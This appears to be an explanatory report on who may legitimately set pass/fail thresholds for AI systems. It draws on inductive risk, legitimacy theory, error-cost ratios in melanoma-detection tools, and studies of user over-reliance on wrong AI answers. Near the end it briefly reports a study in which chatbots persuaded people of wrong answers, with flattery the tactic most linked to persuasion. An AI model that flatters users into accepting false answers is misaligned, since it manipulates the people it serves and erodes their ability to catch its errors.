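# Pass/fail thresholds for AI performance: how they vary by use and who can legitimately set them

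## What a pass/fail threshold is and why its source matters

A pass/fail threshold for an AI system is the level of measured performance or risk that separates systems fit for release, or for a particular use, from those that are not. Hospitals apply such thresholds to diagnostic software, carmakers to driverless cars, and AI companies to chatbots. Testing shows how often a system fails, but someone has to decide what failure rate is acceptable before any result can count as a pass.

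Suppose a language model, a program that writes text in answer to a user's request, gets 3% of factual questions wrong. This figure is its factual error rate, the share of its answers that are false under a stated way of counting. For simplicity, suppose the rate is the same on every subject. A novelist who uses the model to brainstorm plots would lose almost nothing from these errors, and might even get an idea from one. A news site that used it to summarise the day's stories would publish about 30 false statements in every thousand, mostly to readers who won't check them. If nurses on a hospital ward asked it for drug doses, about 30 answers in every thousand would be wrong, and one wrong dose can kill. Most people would pass the model for brainstorming and fail it for dosing, unless a pharmacist checked every answer. News summaries are a harder case, and two editors could disagree about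 them even if both understood the test result correctly.

### Four meanings of "threshold"

Writers on AI use "threshold" for at least four different things. In this report, the word alone means the acceptance threshold, which is the level of measured performance or risk that separates a pass from a fail. An example would be a rule that a program that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, must find 95% of the melanomas in a test. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a program should perform better than dermatologists if a hospital wants it to replace the yearly check-ups they give to high-risk patients. A lower level may be enough if the program only supports family doctors who see the general population.

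A decision cut-off is a setting inside the system. The melanoma program might give every photograph a score between 0 and 1 and report "melanoma" whenever the score exceeds 0.4. If its engineers lower the cut-off to 0.2, the program misses fewer cancers (false negatives) but raises more false alarms (false positives), and it is no better at telling a cancer from a harmless mole. An acceptance threshold for only one kind of error is therefore easy to meet, since a program that flags every photograph finds all the melanomas. Overall accuracy can also mislead. One skin cancer app is advertised as 99.8% accurate, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

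Risk thresholds limit harm directly, by specifying how likely and how severe it may be. For example, American regulators have used a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as the limit for chemicals that damage DNA. A regulator who wants to test products against such a limit still has to derive an acceptance threshold, the test score that would keep the harm below the limit.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer must have specified safeguards in place. For example, an AI company might commit to stronger filters and tighter security once a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. A high score on a test of this ability indicates greater risk. The company may still release a model that crosses the threshold, but only with the safeguards, so crossing it is not necessarily a failure.

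### The value judgement in a threshold

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at the AI developer Google DeepMind, argues that no evaluation of an AI system is neutral in its values. Evaluators choose which harms to measure, which task and metric will stand for each harm, and whose perspectives the test will represent. They then judge whether the resulting number is "good" or "safe enough", so it matters who sets the threshold.

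They make two claims about that last judgement. The first is that acceptable performance may differ from one use to another. False output is likely to matter more in an application that gives access to news than in a creative tool, depending on what users expect and whether they rely on the model as a source of truth. The second is that a threshold is legitimate only if it comes from an adequate institution or process, such as an expert group, a democratic institution, or fair and inclusive deliberation centred on the people the system may affect.

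Weidinger and colleagues make the second claim in a single sentence and give no test of what makes an institution adequate. Their examples also give the decision to quite different groups, and a panel of cardiologists, a parliament and a meeting of heart patients could easily choose three different numbers. They lean towards participation, which they call the ideal for significant decisions, and they want evaluators to document their choices and revise them over time. None of their examples has a developer deciding alone. The claim depends first on whether a threshold really is a value judgement, because if measurement could determine the number, it would matter little who set it.

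Philosophers of science worked on that question long before language models existed. The best-known argument comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We want a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Statistical tests still require this judgment, because whoever runs one must first choose how much risk of a mistaken result to accept. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's statement that the customary levels, such as 5% and 1%, became established without any rigid theoretical justification. He also wondered what probability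 the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". It arises in every test of an AI system. Suppose the threshold for some medical use is a factual error rate of 3%, and a model gets exactly 3 of 100 test questions wrong. A model with a true error rate of 6% would, by luck, do that well or better about one time in seven. The hospital can accept that risk or pay for a longer test. The right choice depends on how much harm a wrong pass would do and how much patients would lose if a longer test delayed a good model. The hospital therefore has to judge both how low the error rate must be and how sure it must be that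 the model meets that limit. Rudner's argument is about the second judgement. The first is clearly a value judgement, because it sets how many wrong doses are tolerable.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) found that inductive risk arises while scientists are still producing their data, well before the final verdict. Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical of rats dosed with dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver three times, for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed and resorted to majority votes, and their count led to looser rules in Maine. A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will tend to make dioxin look safer than it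 is, which favours the industry, while one who calls them all cancerous will tend to make it look more dangerous than it is, which may lead to stricter regulation than necessary.

People who grade a language model's answers meet borderline cases too. If they count half-true answers as correct, the measured error rate may fall from 3% to 2% before anyone has discussed a threshold. However, Douglas argues that scientists don't need to weigh the consequences of an error when the chance of error is negligible or when an error would have no effect outside the research. Wanting something to be true is also still a bad reason to believe it. A hospital that fears wrong doses has reason to demand a lower error rate, but not to misreport the rate it measured.

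### Reporting a probability and leaving the decision to others

Testers could report how probable it is that the system meets a given standard and let somebody else decide what to do. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, gave the classic defence of this position. He agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all.

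His example is a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample establish a definite probability that the whole batch is free of active virus. That probability might be high enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but too low to justify inoculating children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all must therefore fail either the veterinarian or the physician. Always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for every less demanding use. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the veterinarian and the physician can each weigh it against their own stakes. Jeffrey illustrated this with a skater who believes, at odds of four to one, that the ice on a lake will hold. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, the skater should go, because the expected gain is four times the expected loss. If the soaking is ten times as bad, the skater should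 stay on the shore, even with the same belief about the ice.

Rudner had foreseen the move and thought it failed, because stating a probability already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, though he allowed that this and other difficulties might be fatal to his own account. The liver slides seem to me the more damaging objection, because they show that value judgements enter before there is a probability to report. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics were right to fault Rudner's original argument, then rebuilds it based on the form in which advisers have to communicate their results.

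Testers of AI systems can still partly follow Jeffrey by publishing error rates for each kind of question, with their uncertainty, and leaving newspapers and hospitals to draw their own conclusions. Weidinger and colleagues similarly recommend running general tests as early as possible and sharing the results openly, so that product developers can judge whether a model suits their purpose.

This solution does not work for a pass/fail verdict, because the verdict is the decision that Jeffrey wanted scientists to leave to others. A hospital either lets its nurses use the model or does not. Jeffrey saw this difficulty in the skater's case. A bettor can adjust the stake to the strength of a belief, but a skater cannot adjust how much is at risk if the ice breaks. The only alternative he allowed was for the scientist to make a separate decision for each use. For AI, that is an argument against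 giving a general-purpose model a single pass for both brainstorming and drug doses. Whoever decides about each use must still make the value judgement.

That person often decides on behalf of others. The physician with the vaccine can at least talk to the child's parents. But a man arrested because a face search wrongly matched his photograph had no say in how many false matches were acceptable, and publishing the rate in advance would have done little for him.

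### Legitimacy

If no measurement settles the threshold, and the people who bear the errors often don't choose it, they need some other reason to accept it. Political theorists call a decision legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept it even though they would have decided otherwise. *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy* (Scharpf, 2007) starts from the basic problem of any political system, which is getting people to accept exercises of authority that go against what they want. A hospital faces the same problem on a smaller scale when it settles for one wrong dose in a thousand and a patient would have insisted on one in ten thousand.

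The idea of legitimacy extends beyond the state, although companies and standards bodies are not governments and a dissatisfied customer can sometimes go elsewhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* entry, the contemporary literature tends to find the older restriction to states and their institutions too narrow.

Scharpf divided democratic legitimacy into input and output, following Abraham Lincoln's government "by the people" and "for the people". Input legitimacy comes from participation, and output legitimacy comes from how well the resulting policies solve problems. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2013) added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process in between. It depends on whether that process is effective, transparent and open to the people it concerns, and whether those in charge are accountable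 for it. For the drug-dose threshold, input legitimacy depends on whether patients, nurses and pharmacists helped choose the number. Throughput legitimacy depends on such things as whether the hospital published its reasons and whether anyone on the committee had a stake in the supplier. Output legitimacy depends on what happens to patients once the model is in use.

Schmidt argues that more participation can sometimes make up for mediocre results, and good results for a lack of participation. A good process is unlikely to make the public overlook bad results or minimal participation, but a corrupt or biased one casts doubt on a decision however many people took part and however well it works. If a hospital let its supplier set the threshold, that would cast doubt on the decision even if the number turned out to be sensible.

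Theorists disagree about how much weight results deserve. Scharpf, in a German-language essay, reports that some colleagues think treating output as equal to participation distorts the democratic principle. He has moved the other way and would now put output first, arguing that people need government to solve problems that individuals, voluntary cooperation and markets cannot. Inductive risk makes it difficult to rely on output when judging AI thresholds. Suppose a melanoma program finds 40 more cancers a year and sends 2,000 more healthy people for a biopsy. Whether that is a good result depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy, which is what people disagreed about when they set the threshold. Everyone may agree from the results that a threshold was a mistake, for instance if patients die of wrong doses that nobody expected. In contested cases, legitimacy has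 to depend partly on who took part and how they decided.

*The Legitimation of Power* (Beetham, 1991), which examines the legitimacy of states, treats legality as separate from the justification of the rules and from popular consent. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 shows how a threshold can be legal without the other two. The Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, guideline or court ruling that specifies the appropriate level, and in most cases the company that supplies a system may assess its own compliance. A company can therefore satisfy the law with a number it chose itself, without consulting anyone the system's errors will affect.

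Legitimacy also differs from public acceptance. Scharpf separates the arguments that could oblige people to comply from the evidence that they do comply. He distrusts much of that evidence because what people say in surveys is only loosely connected to what they do, and they may obey because they fear a penalty. Widespread use of an AI system is equally poor evidence that its threshold is legitimate. Millions of people can use a chatbot every day without knowing how often it gets facts wrong, or because their employer bought it. Conversely, a threshold that doctors and patients worked out carefully and in public may be unpopular with people who wanted the product a year sooner.

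## Turning the costs of different errors into a threshold

A melanoma program that finds more cancers usually also raises more false alarms, so whoever sets its threshold has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide the task into four choices for the developer: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on and what level counts as a pass. Each choice involves judging which harms are tolerable, and the choice of metric can determine which system is judged best before anyone has discussed a threshold.

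### Selecting and balancing metrics

Suppose two systems examine 1,000 people, 10 of whom have melanoma. System A has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning it flags 95% of the people with melanoma, and a specificity of 80%, meaning it clears 80% of the people without it. System B has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The table shows the results to expect on average from each, and from a useless system that clears everybody.

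| | System A | System B | Clears everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas missed | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| False alarms | 198 | 49.5 | 0 |
| Accuracy (share of all answers that are right) | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| Precision (share of flagged people who have melanoma) | 5% | 14% | – |
| Balanced accuracy (mean of sensitivity and specificity) | 87.5% | 87.5% | 50% |
| Share of all-clears that are right | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.0% |

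The useless program has the highest accuracy because so few of the people have melanoma. B scores better than A on precision, which doesn't count missed melanomas, but worse on sensitivity, which doesn't count false alarms.

The 99.8% accuracy advertised for the skin cancer app DERM is probably not its overall accuracy. The headline of Associated Press' *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate* (2025) adds "in ruling out cancer". Rated Doctor's *NICE Approves AI Tool to Triage Skin Cancer*, an article on a health website, describes 99.8% as how often DERM is right when it rules out melanoma. That figure matters to a patient who has just been told a mole is harmless, but it tends to be high whenever a disease is rare. System B reaches 99.8% while missing one melanoma in five. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London, which uses DERM, reports 97% for detecting skin cancer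 and 99.96% for ruling out melanoma. Neither figure shows how many healthy people DERM flags.

Developers often combine several metrics into one score, which leaves them with a single threshold to set but hides how much weight each kind of error carries. For example, A and B have the same balanced accuracy, but B misses 1.5 more melanomas than A and raises 148.5 fewer false alarms. Rating them as equal therefore means treating one miss as being as bad as 99 false alarms. That ratio is the number of healthy people for every person with melanoma, and nobody chose it as a measure of how bad a miss is. In a clinic where one patient in ten had melanoma, the same metric would make a miss only 9 times as bad as a false alarm.

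The F-score, another popular combination, has a setting that shifts its emphasis between precision and sensitivity. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that the effect of this setting isn't linear, so developers who know their priority may still struggle to express it, and an auditor will struggle to work it out afterwards. Reporting each metric separately is more transparent, but somebody still has to set a threshold for each one and decide which should be stricter.

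### From costs to a cut-off

A more direct method is to start with the costs of the errors. Let *p* be the probability that a person has melanoma, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss, and suppose that a correct answer costs nothing. Flagging the person is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is $(1-p) \times C_{FP}$. Clearing the person is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is $p \times C_{FN}$. Flagging is the cheaper option when the second amount is larger than the first, which is the case when

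$$p > C_{FP} / (C_{FP} + C_{FN})$$

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. The decision cut-off is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 1/51, or about 2%, if a miss is 50 times worse than a false alarm. In the second case, the program should flag a mole even when it is almost 98% likely to be harmless. The cut-off depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other, so nobody has to put a price in pounds on a biopsy or a death.

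The rule works only if the program's probabilities are calibrated, as *To do or not to do* (2021) notes, meaning that among moles given a 2% chance of melanoma, about 2% should turn out to be melanomas. Some programs produce scores that only rank moles from less to more suspicious. Their developers can instead try many cut-offs on a separate set of cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

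The same ratio helps in deciding whether a whole system is good enough. Multiplying the system's misses by the ratio and adding its false alarms gives its total harm, measured in false alarms. If a miss is 50 times worse than a false alarm, the total per thousand people is 223 for A and 149.5 for B, so B is better. If a miss is 200 times worse, the total is 298 for A and 449.5 for B, so A is better. The totals are equal when a miss is 99 times worse.

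A program should at least do better than no program. Clearing everybody produces 10 misses, and flagging everybody produces 990 false alarms. B is therefore worth using only if a miss is more than about 6 times as bad as a false alarm. A is worth using only if a miss is less than 1,584 times as bad, since beyond that it would be better to send all 1,000 people to a specialist. A hospital could set its acceptance threshold as a maximum weighted total of errors, based on these alternatives, its current practice or something stricter. Medical statisticians make a similar comparison in decision curve analysis, which counts the cancers a test finds and subtracts its false alarms, weighted by the same ratio.

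### Where the ratio comes from

Research can establish part of the ratio. Doctors can estimate how much a year's delay raises the risk of dying from melanoma, and how often a biopsy causes an infection or a bad scar. But no study can show how many needless biopsies are as bad as one death.

False alarms also harm people the program never assessed. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from the body that assesses treatments for England's National Health Service (NHS), reports that dermatologists in the UK receive 1.2 million referrals a year. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those turn out to be cancer. People with painful skin conditions such as psoriasis wait longer for an appointment as a result. Someone who considers only the patient with the mole will choose a higher ratio than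 someone who also considers the patients waiting.

Patients also disagree about how bad each error is. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Another man who wanted a biopsy at 5% would consider it 19 times as bad, and neither would have miscalculated. A doctor can use a different threshold for each man, but the threshold for approving a program has to apply to everyone, so whatever ratio it is based on, some patients would have chosen a different one.

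### Replacing a specialist, triage and helping a general practitioner

A program's threshold depends on how the program is used, because its use determines what happens after an error. In the PROVE-AI study, researchers set a melanoma program's cut-off for 95% sensitivity. The program found 96.8% of the melanomas, but its specificity was only 37.4%, so it also flagged about six in ten of the other lesions. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* observes that this would mean a lot of unnecessary work if every positive result led to a biopsy. If doctors treated the result as one piece of information among several, the effect would depend on when they followed it.

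A program that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-up needs a strict threshold, because a mole it clears might not be examined again until the following year. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think a triage tool, which helps give scarce appointments to the patients most likely to need them, might be acceptable even if it performed worse than the existing procedure.

That is reasonable if the patients whom the tool ranks low still see a specialist later. DERM, by contrast, analyses photographs of a lesion after a general practitioner has made an urgent referral. If it labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway, and when the NHS uses DERM in its automated form, no dermatologist checks that decision. If it labels the lesion suspicious, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely, which costs the NHS £8.20. A false alarm is therefore cheap, but a miss can do as much harm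 as if DERM had openly replaced the specialist, so its sensitivity should have to meet the stricter standard. Low specificity would mainly make DERM pointless, because dermatologists would have to review most cases anyway. Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral*, conclude that DERM could halve the number of patients referred to dermatologists while still identifying 95% of skin cancers, though its effect in practice remains unclear.

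The choice between A and B also depends on what share of patients have the disease. Suppose A and B detected every kind of skin cancer as well as they detect melanoma, and a hospital used them on 1,000 urgent referrals, 60 of whom had cancer. A would miss 3 cancers and raise 188 false alarms, and B would miss 12 and raise 47. The two would be equally good if a miss were about 16 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with 99 times in the original example. A hospital that considers a miss 50 times as bad should therefore use B on the original group and A on the urgent referrals.

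When a program helps general practitioners, a doctor chooses the cases it assesses and makes the final decision. DermaSensor is a handheld device that American doctors who are not dermatologists use only on lesions they already find suspicious. Innolitics' *DermaSensor*, a web page that reproduces the decision summary of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the device's sensitivity as 95.5% and its specificity as 20.7%. Primary care doctors who assessed the same lesions had a sensitivity of 83.0% and a specificity of 54.2%. The FDA accepted so many false alarms because a miss is far more dangerous and because the device only contributes to the doctor's decision. The more relevant test is therefore how doctors perform with it. In a study of 108 doctors, the device raised their sensitivity from 82.0% to 91.4% and lowered their specificity from 44.2% to 32.4%.

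An FDA advisory panel wanted higher sensitivity and specificity from devices that work alone than from devices that assist a doctor (FDA, *24 Hour Summary*, 2022). According to the meeting minutes (FDA, 2022), devices for laypeople should meet essentially the same standards as devices for professionals, and some members wanted even stricter ones.

Under the FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), a device that assists dermatologists must now detect at least 90% of lesions with a high potential to spread, unless the manufacturer can justify a lower figure. The order sets no minimum specificity and requires only a clinical justification. It does not cover triage, for which the FDA would need more data.

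MelaFind, an earlier device that the FDA approved in 2011, shows why specificity needs as much attention as sensitivity. Innolitics' *MELAFIND* lists its acceptance criterion as a sensitivity of at least 95%. The device achieved 98.3%, with a specificity of 10.6%. Its makers later discontinued it, and *Learnings from the First AI-enabled Skin Cancer Device*, an article on the website of its competitor DermaSensor, lists unnecessary biopsies among the reasons.

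### Representative data and subgroups

All these percentages depend on the patients and photographs in the test. *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* describes a program already on sale that found only 63.2% of the melanomas at two Australian general practices, with a specificity of 53.9%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues list several ways a test can fail to represent real use. The photographs may come from different cameras, or include too few difficult cases. If a developer uses some of a patient's photographs for training and others for testing, the result may poorly predict performance on new patients.

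A program can pass a representative test despite a serious failure if the threshold applies only to its average performance. People from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for less than 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses in the UK, according to NICE. A program could miss all of their cancers and still have an overall sensitivity of 99.5%. Weighting errors by a cost ratio does not solve this problem, because the ratio compares misses with false alarms regardless of who suffers them.

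Requiring a program to pass in every subgroup is unreliable when the samples are small. Suppose a program must find at least 90% of the melanomas in each subgroup, and the test includes 10 melanomas per subgroup. A program with a true detection rate of only 80% in one subgroup would still pass there 38% of the time. If the true rate were 95% in all of ten subgroups, the program would fail in at least one of them 59% of the time. Samples are even smaller for subgroups defined by a combination of characteristics. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, a developer can match the test set to the population by sex and by ethnicity and still misjudge how the program performs on Black women.

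DermaSensor's main trial had 1,005 participants but included only 12 melanomas or severely atypical moles in people with the three darkest of six skin types (5, 6 and 1 in the three types). The device flagged 10 of the 12 and primary care doctors flagged 8, which the FDA took to suggest a margin of safety. However, 10 out of 12 is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere between about 52% and 98%. In its summary, the FDA acknowledges the shortage of data and advises doctors to rely mainly on their own clinical concern when deciding whether to refer these patients.

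Regulators have several ways to deal with a group too small to test. The FDA's 2026 order requires manufacturers to analyse subgroups and to name on the label any group for which they have not validated the device, but sets no separate pass level for each group. Its panel would have let some devices go on sale for the populations already tested, though members worried that companies might then lose the motivation to collect data from people with darker skin. As extra protection, NICE's guidance says a health professional must review the case of anyone with black or brown skin during the three years in which DERM's makers collect more evidence. NICE kept this recommendation when it reviewed the guidance in March 2026.

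NICE's approach seems the best of these because it neither treats a lack of evidence as a pass nor denies anyone the program. It still depends on the quality of the review, and a human check is not automatically safe. DERM's makers told NICE that health professionals diagnose skin lesions less accurately in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. Where a group is large enough to test, it makes sense to set a minimum for that group as well as a threshold for the average.

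### Whether the costs belong on one scale

Some people reject the whole calculation. Using a cost ratio means assuming that a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service can be measured on the same scale, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note is ethically controversial. A critic might accept that both matter but deny that any number of wasted appointments could be as bad as a death.

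Defenders of the method reply that every cut-off implies a ratio, even if nobody states it. If a program flags moles whenever the probability of melanoma exceeds *p*, it treats one miss as being as bad as (1 − *p*)/*p* false alarms. A cut-off of 10% implies a ratio of 9, and a cut-off of 1% implies 99. *The What-If Tool* (2019) describes software that finds the best cut-off for a given cost ratio and assumes a ratio of 1 if the user doesn't enter one. For a rare cancer, a ratio of 1 could mean clearing almost everybody.

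Doctors also balance one kind of error against the other, but without a formula. *Teledermatology vs. Face-to-Face Dermatology for the Diagnosis of Melanoma* reviews studies of remote diagnosis. In one, a dermatologist working from photographs had a sensitivity of 98.1% and a specificity of 30.4%. In another, the figures were 92.9% and 80.3%. The studies used different patients and photographs, but the first dermatologist was probably also more cautious.

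Regulators' decisions also imply limits on the ratio. If doctors performed as they did in the DermaSensor study, but with the mix of lesions in the main trial, the device would help them catch about 21 more cancers and lead them to refer about 160 more benign lesions. On those figures, approving the device makes sense only if a missed cancer is at least 8 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. Most people would probably agree that it is, but the FDA never states the comparison in its summary.

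The reply shows that the trade-off can't be avoided, but not that the implied ratio is right, or even that anyone believes in it. A committee that chose a 5% cut-off out of habit has not decided that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, which is a good reason to state the ratio. Another reason is consistency. Suppose one clinic's cut-off implies a ratio of 10 and another's implies 200. If the second clinic accepted one more miss, it would avoid roughly 200 false alarms, and the first could find about 20 more cancers by accepting that many more false alarms.

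People who can't agree on a number can often agree on a range. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* shows a program's net benefit across many cut-offs, because any single cut-off would represent only one preference. A committee choosing between A and B could likewise consider a range of ratios. If its members' ratios all lay between 20 and 80, they should choose B, and if they all lay between 120 and 500, they should choose A. They would need to resolve their disagreement only if some ratios were below 99 and others above it.

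## How user reliance changes the acceptable rate of factual errors

A melanoma program performs one task, so a hospital can roughly predict the consequences of each kind of error. A language model answers questions for novelists, lawyers and nurses, and the same false statement might be harmless to one of them but lead to a lawsuit for another. The acceptable rate of factual errors therefore depends on how likely people are to act on a wrong answer and how much they lose if they do.

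### A simple model

Let *e* be the error rate, *r* the probability that a user acts on a wrong answer, *c* the probability that somebody catches the error before it does harm, and *L* the loss if nobody does. The expected harm per answer is then

$$e \times r \times (1-c) \times L$$

For a harm budget of *h* per answer, the highest acceptable error rate is

$$e_{\max} = \frac{h}{r(1-c)L}$$

In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the rules on AI in New York's courts, Williams (2026) similarly breaks failure down into how often it happens, how severe it is and how likely someone is to catch it in time.

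Suppose one unit of harm is 15 wasted minutes and *h* is 0.01, which allows 15 wasted minutes per hundred answers. The table applies this limit to three uses.

| Use | *r* | *c* | *L* | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming a novel | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 10% |
| Court filing | 0.9 | 0.7 | 100 | 0.04% |
| Court filing with thorough checks | 0.9 | 0.99 | 100 | 1.1% |

The model from the start of the report, which gets 3% of questions wrong, is easily good enough for the novelist. For an ordinary court filing, its error rate would be 81 times the acceptable rate. Thorough checks raise the acceptable rate for a filing 30-fold, even though the lawyer is just as willing to act on the answers and an uncaught error does just as much harm.

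The inputs are only illustrative, and using the same budget everywhere is a value choice. It equates a hundred novelists who each waste 15 minutes with one client who loses the equivalent of 25 hours, which raises the same difficulty as weighing missed cancers against false alarms. The novelists also chose to use the model, whereas the client may not know that the lawyer used it. A budget per answer also doesn't account for volume, so a chatbot that gave ten million answers a day could stay within it and still do 100,000 units of harm daily.

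### How often people accept wrong answers

The value of *r* has to describe what people do with wrong answers specifically. If people could reliably tell wrong answers from right ones, they could trust a model most of the time and still come to little harm. Recent experiments suggest that they often can't tell the difference.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026). They picked details that their language model almost always got wrong and let participants decline any question. In one of their five experiments, people working alone declined 44% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 3%. In another, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30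 points to 76. When the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, people declined 1% of questions instead of 35%.

Few people remember what a character's hair looked like, so these participants had little reason to doubt the AI. But people also struggled when they could work out the answer by reasoning. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared four ways of presenting AI predictions on questions from the American law school admission test. Adding an explanation written by a language model worked best, but even then people recovered from only 47.5% of the wrong predictions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answering 122 questions from a low-confidence subset adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

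In a study by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin disease, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician abandoned the right answer.

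Some studies report much lower figures, partly because they divide by a different total. According to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), AI misled quiz teams in only 1.7% of the cases in which they were right at first, but those cases include questions on which the AI was also right and could not have misled them. Measured the same way, the physicians' figure falls from 35% to 3.3%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 12 harmful adoptions of a wrong prediction in 5,264 observations by pathologists, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so it did harm in 10% of the cases where it could have. The larger percentages are the right ones for *r* because the error rate already accounts for how rarely the system is wrong.

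### What makes a wrong answer convincing

Citations can make errors more persuasive, although they should help users catch them. In the skin disease study, physicians who had the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. The groups are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random, so some of the wrong answers that seemed to have support may have been more plausible anyway. Still, the physicians had read the sources specifically to judge them, which is more than most users do.

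Two larger experiments varied the citations, but they measured trust, not whether people acted on the answers. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed search results to 4,927 Americans and found that reference links raised trust in AI answers about as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found that even randomly chosen citations raised trust, and that people who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Adding citations may therefore raise *r* for everyone but *c* only for the few who click.

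Li and Aral also tested the effect of highlighting passages in which the AI had high or low confidence. Both kinds of highlighting made people trust the answer less. This might reduce the harm from wrong answers, but it would also lead people to ignore some right ones.

The evidence on fluency is weaker. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) had people evaluate answers from several models in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and let well-written but wrong answers pass, though the account is mainly qualitative. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations with a chatbot to a bare statement of its answer. The conversations were much more persuasive, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuasion. But a conversation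 supplies arguments as well as fluent prose, so the comparison doesn't isolate fluency.

Expertise only partly protects people from relying on wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Reading an image differs from checking a factual claim, but the quiz study also found that a team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using AI. A threshold that assumes professionals will catch most errors needs evidence from professionals using the system.

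### Whether reliance rises as systems improve

If people check a system less as it gets better, an error rate that was safe when they checked more may become unsafe, because harm rises in proportion to both the error rate and the share of errors that users miss. It is less certain that people do check less as systems improve.

Jones and colleagues come closest to testing it. Their participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth measured how persuasive it was after that. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the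 figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the track record made no difference.

People relied heavily on a good chatbot from the beginning and became more cautious only when they saw it make mistakes. This is a concern because, as systems improve, users see fewer of the mistakes that would make them check.

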